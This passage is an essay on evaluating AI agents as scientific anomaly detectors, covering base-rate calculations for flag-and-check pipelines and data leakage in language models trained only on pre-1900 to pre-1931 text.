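Suppose an agent reads 1,000 results, 10 of which are real anomalies. It flags 80 per cent of the real anomalies and 5 per cent of the other results. An independent second check then passes 90 per cent of the real flags and 10 per cent of the false ones.

| | Real anomalies | Ordinary results | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the agent | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
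| Passed by the second check | 7.2 | 4.95 | 59% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a result is real by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. The odds start at 10 to 990. The agent multiplies them by 16 and the second check by 9:

(10/990) × 16 × 9 ≈ 1.45, or 59 per cent.

The second check removes most of the false alarms but also loses one in ten of the real anomalies that the agent had found, so the overall hit rate falls from 80 to 72 per cent. The lost anomalies are among about 45 rejected flags, of which fewer than 2 per cent are real. Re-examining them all would take a lot of work, but keeping them in a register takes little and allows the agent to notice if one recurs.

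The second check is much less useful if it makes many of the same mistakes as the agent. If it passes half of the false flags, only 23 per cent of the results that pass are real. Even with an independent check, the share falls to 13 per cent if there is only one real anomaly in 1,000 results instead of ten.

A hit rate measured on planted anomalies will be too high if real ones are harder to spot. Estimating the false alarm rate requires ordinary results that someone has checked carefully. Each test also needs several runs. In two of the tasks from Ríos-García and colleagues, identifying molecules and identifying ions, the chance that every run succeeded fell below 5 per cent within four to six runs.

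### Models trained on text from before a discovery

The historical cases would be natural tests if ordinary models had not already learned how they ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the explanations had their usual names and 48 per cent when they had neutral labels; chance was 50 per cent. Even with neutral labels, it recognised relativity every time, apparently from the form of the equations. The results suggest that the model was recalling the answers, though the test covered only five episodes, two of them invented.

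*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a stricter test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Several such models now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built Talkie, which they present in *Introducing talkie*, from text published before 1931. GPT-1900 is a smaller model with a cut-off of 1900. Luo and colleagues asked all three about historical events, and counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information to the question:

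| Model | Correct about events before its cut-off | Correct about later events |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Any correct answer about a later event suggests that later text leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave only the first year of each series, so later volumes passed the filter. Modern text can also enter when developers use a current model to teach the historical one to answer questions. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in old documents. On the page for another version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the developer acknowledges that the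 standard version includes some text from after 1900.

The low leakage figures understate how much later material was in the training text, because the models can reproduce little of that text. If TypewriterLM recalls the later events it was trained on at the same rate as earlier ones, getting 0.6 per cent of later events correct implies that roughly 3 per cent of them were in its training text. A single passage about relativity in that text could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

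A failure would also be hard to interpret. TypewriterLM answered 27.9 per cent of a set of difficult school science questions correctly, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. A model this weak could fail Hassabis's test even if a stronger one would pass.

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of the model trained to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test. Physicists in 1900 had to pick these observations out from many that did not matter, but the developer already knew which ones did. The exercise therefore doesn't test whether a model would notice an anomaly, only whether it can explain one it is given.

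*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) leaves more of the choice to the system. It generates research questions from papers published before a cutoff date and scores them by what scientists in the field did over the next five years. This rewards questions that scientists soon took up, so a system that had proposed looking for ulcer bacteria in 1955 would have scored badly.

Artificial worlds with invented laws avoid leakage, but their designers still decide what counts as an anomaly. King considers an unsolved problem the strongest test, with the question and the agent's starting information fixed before anyone knows the answer. Alignment researchers are well placed to run such tests, because each new model behaves in ways that no existing text describes. They could have agents flag odd results from a new model before anyone else has studied it, and then check which of those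 results were real anomalies.
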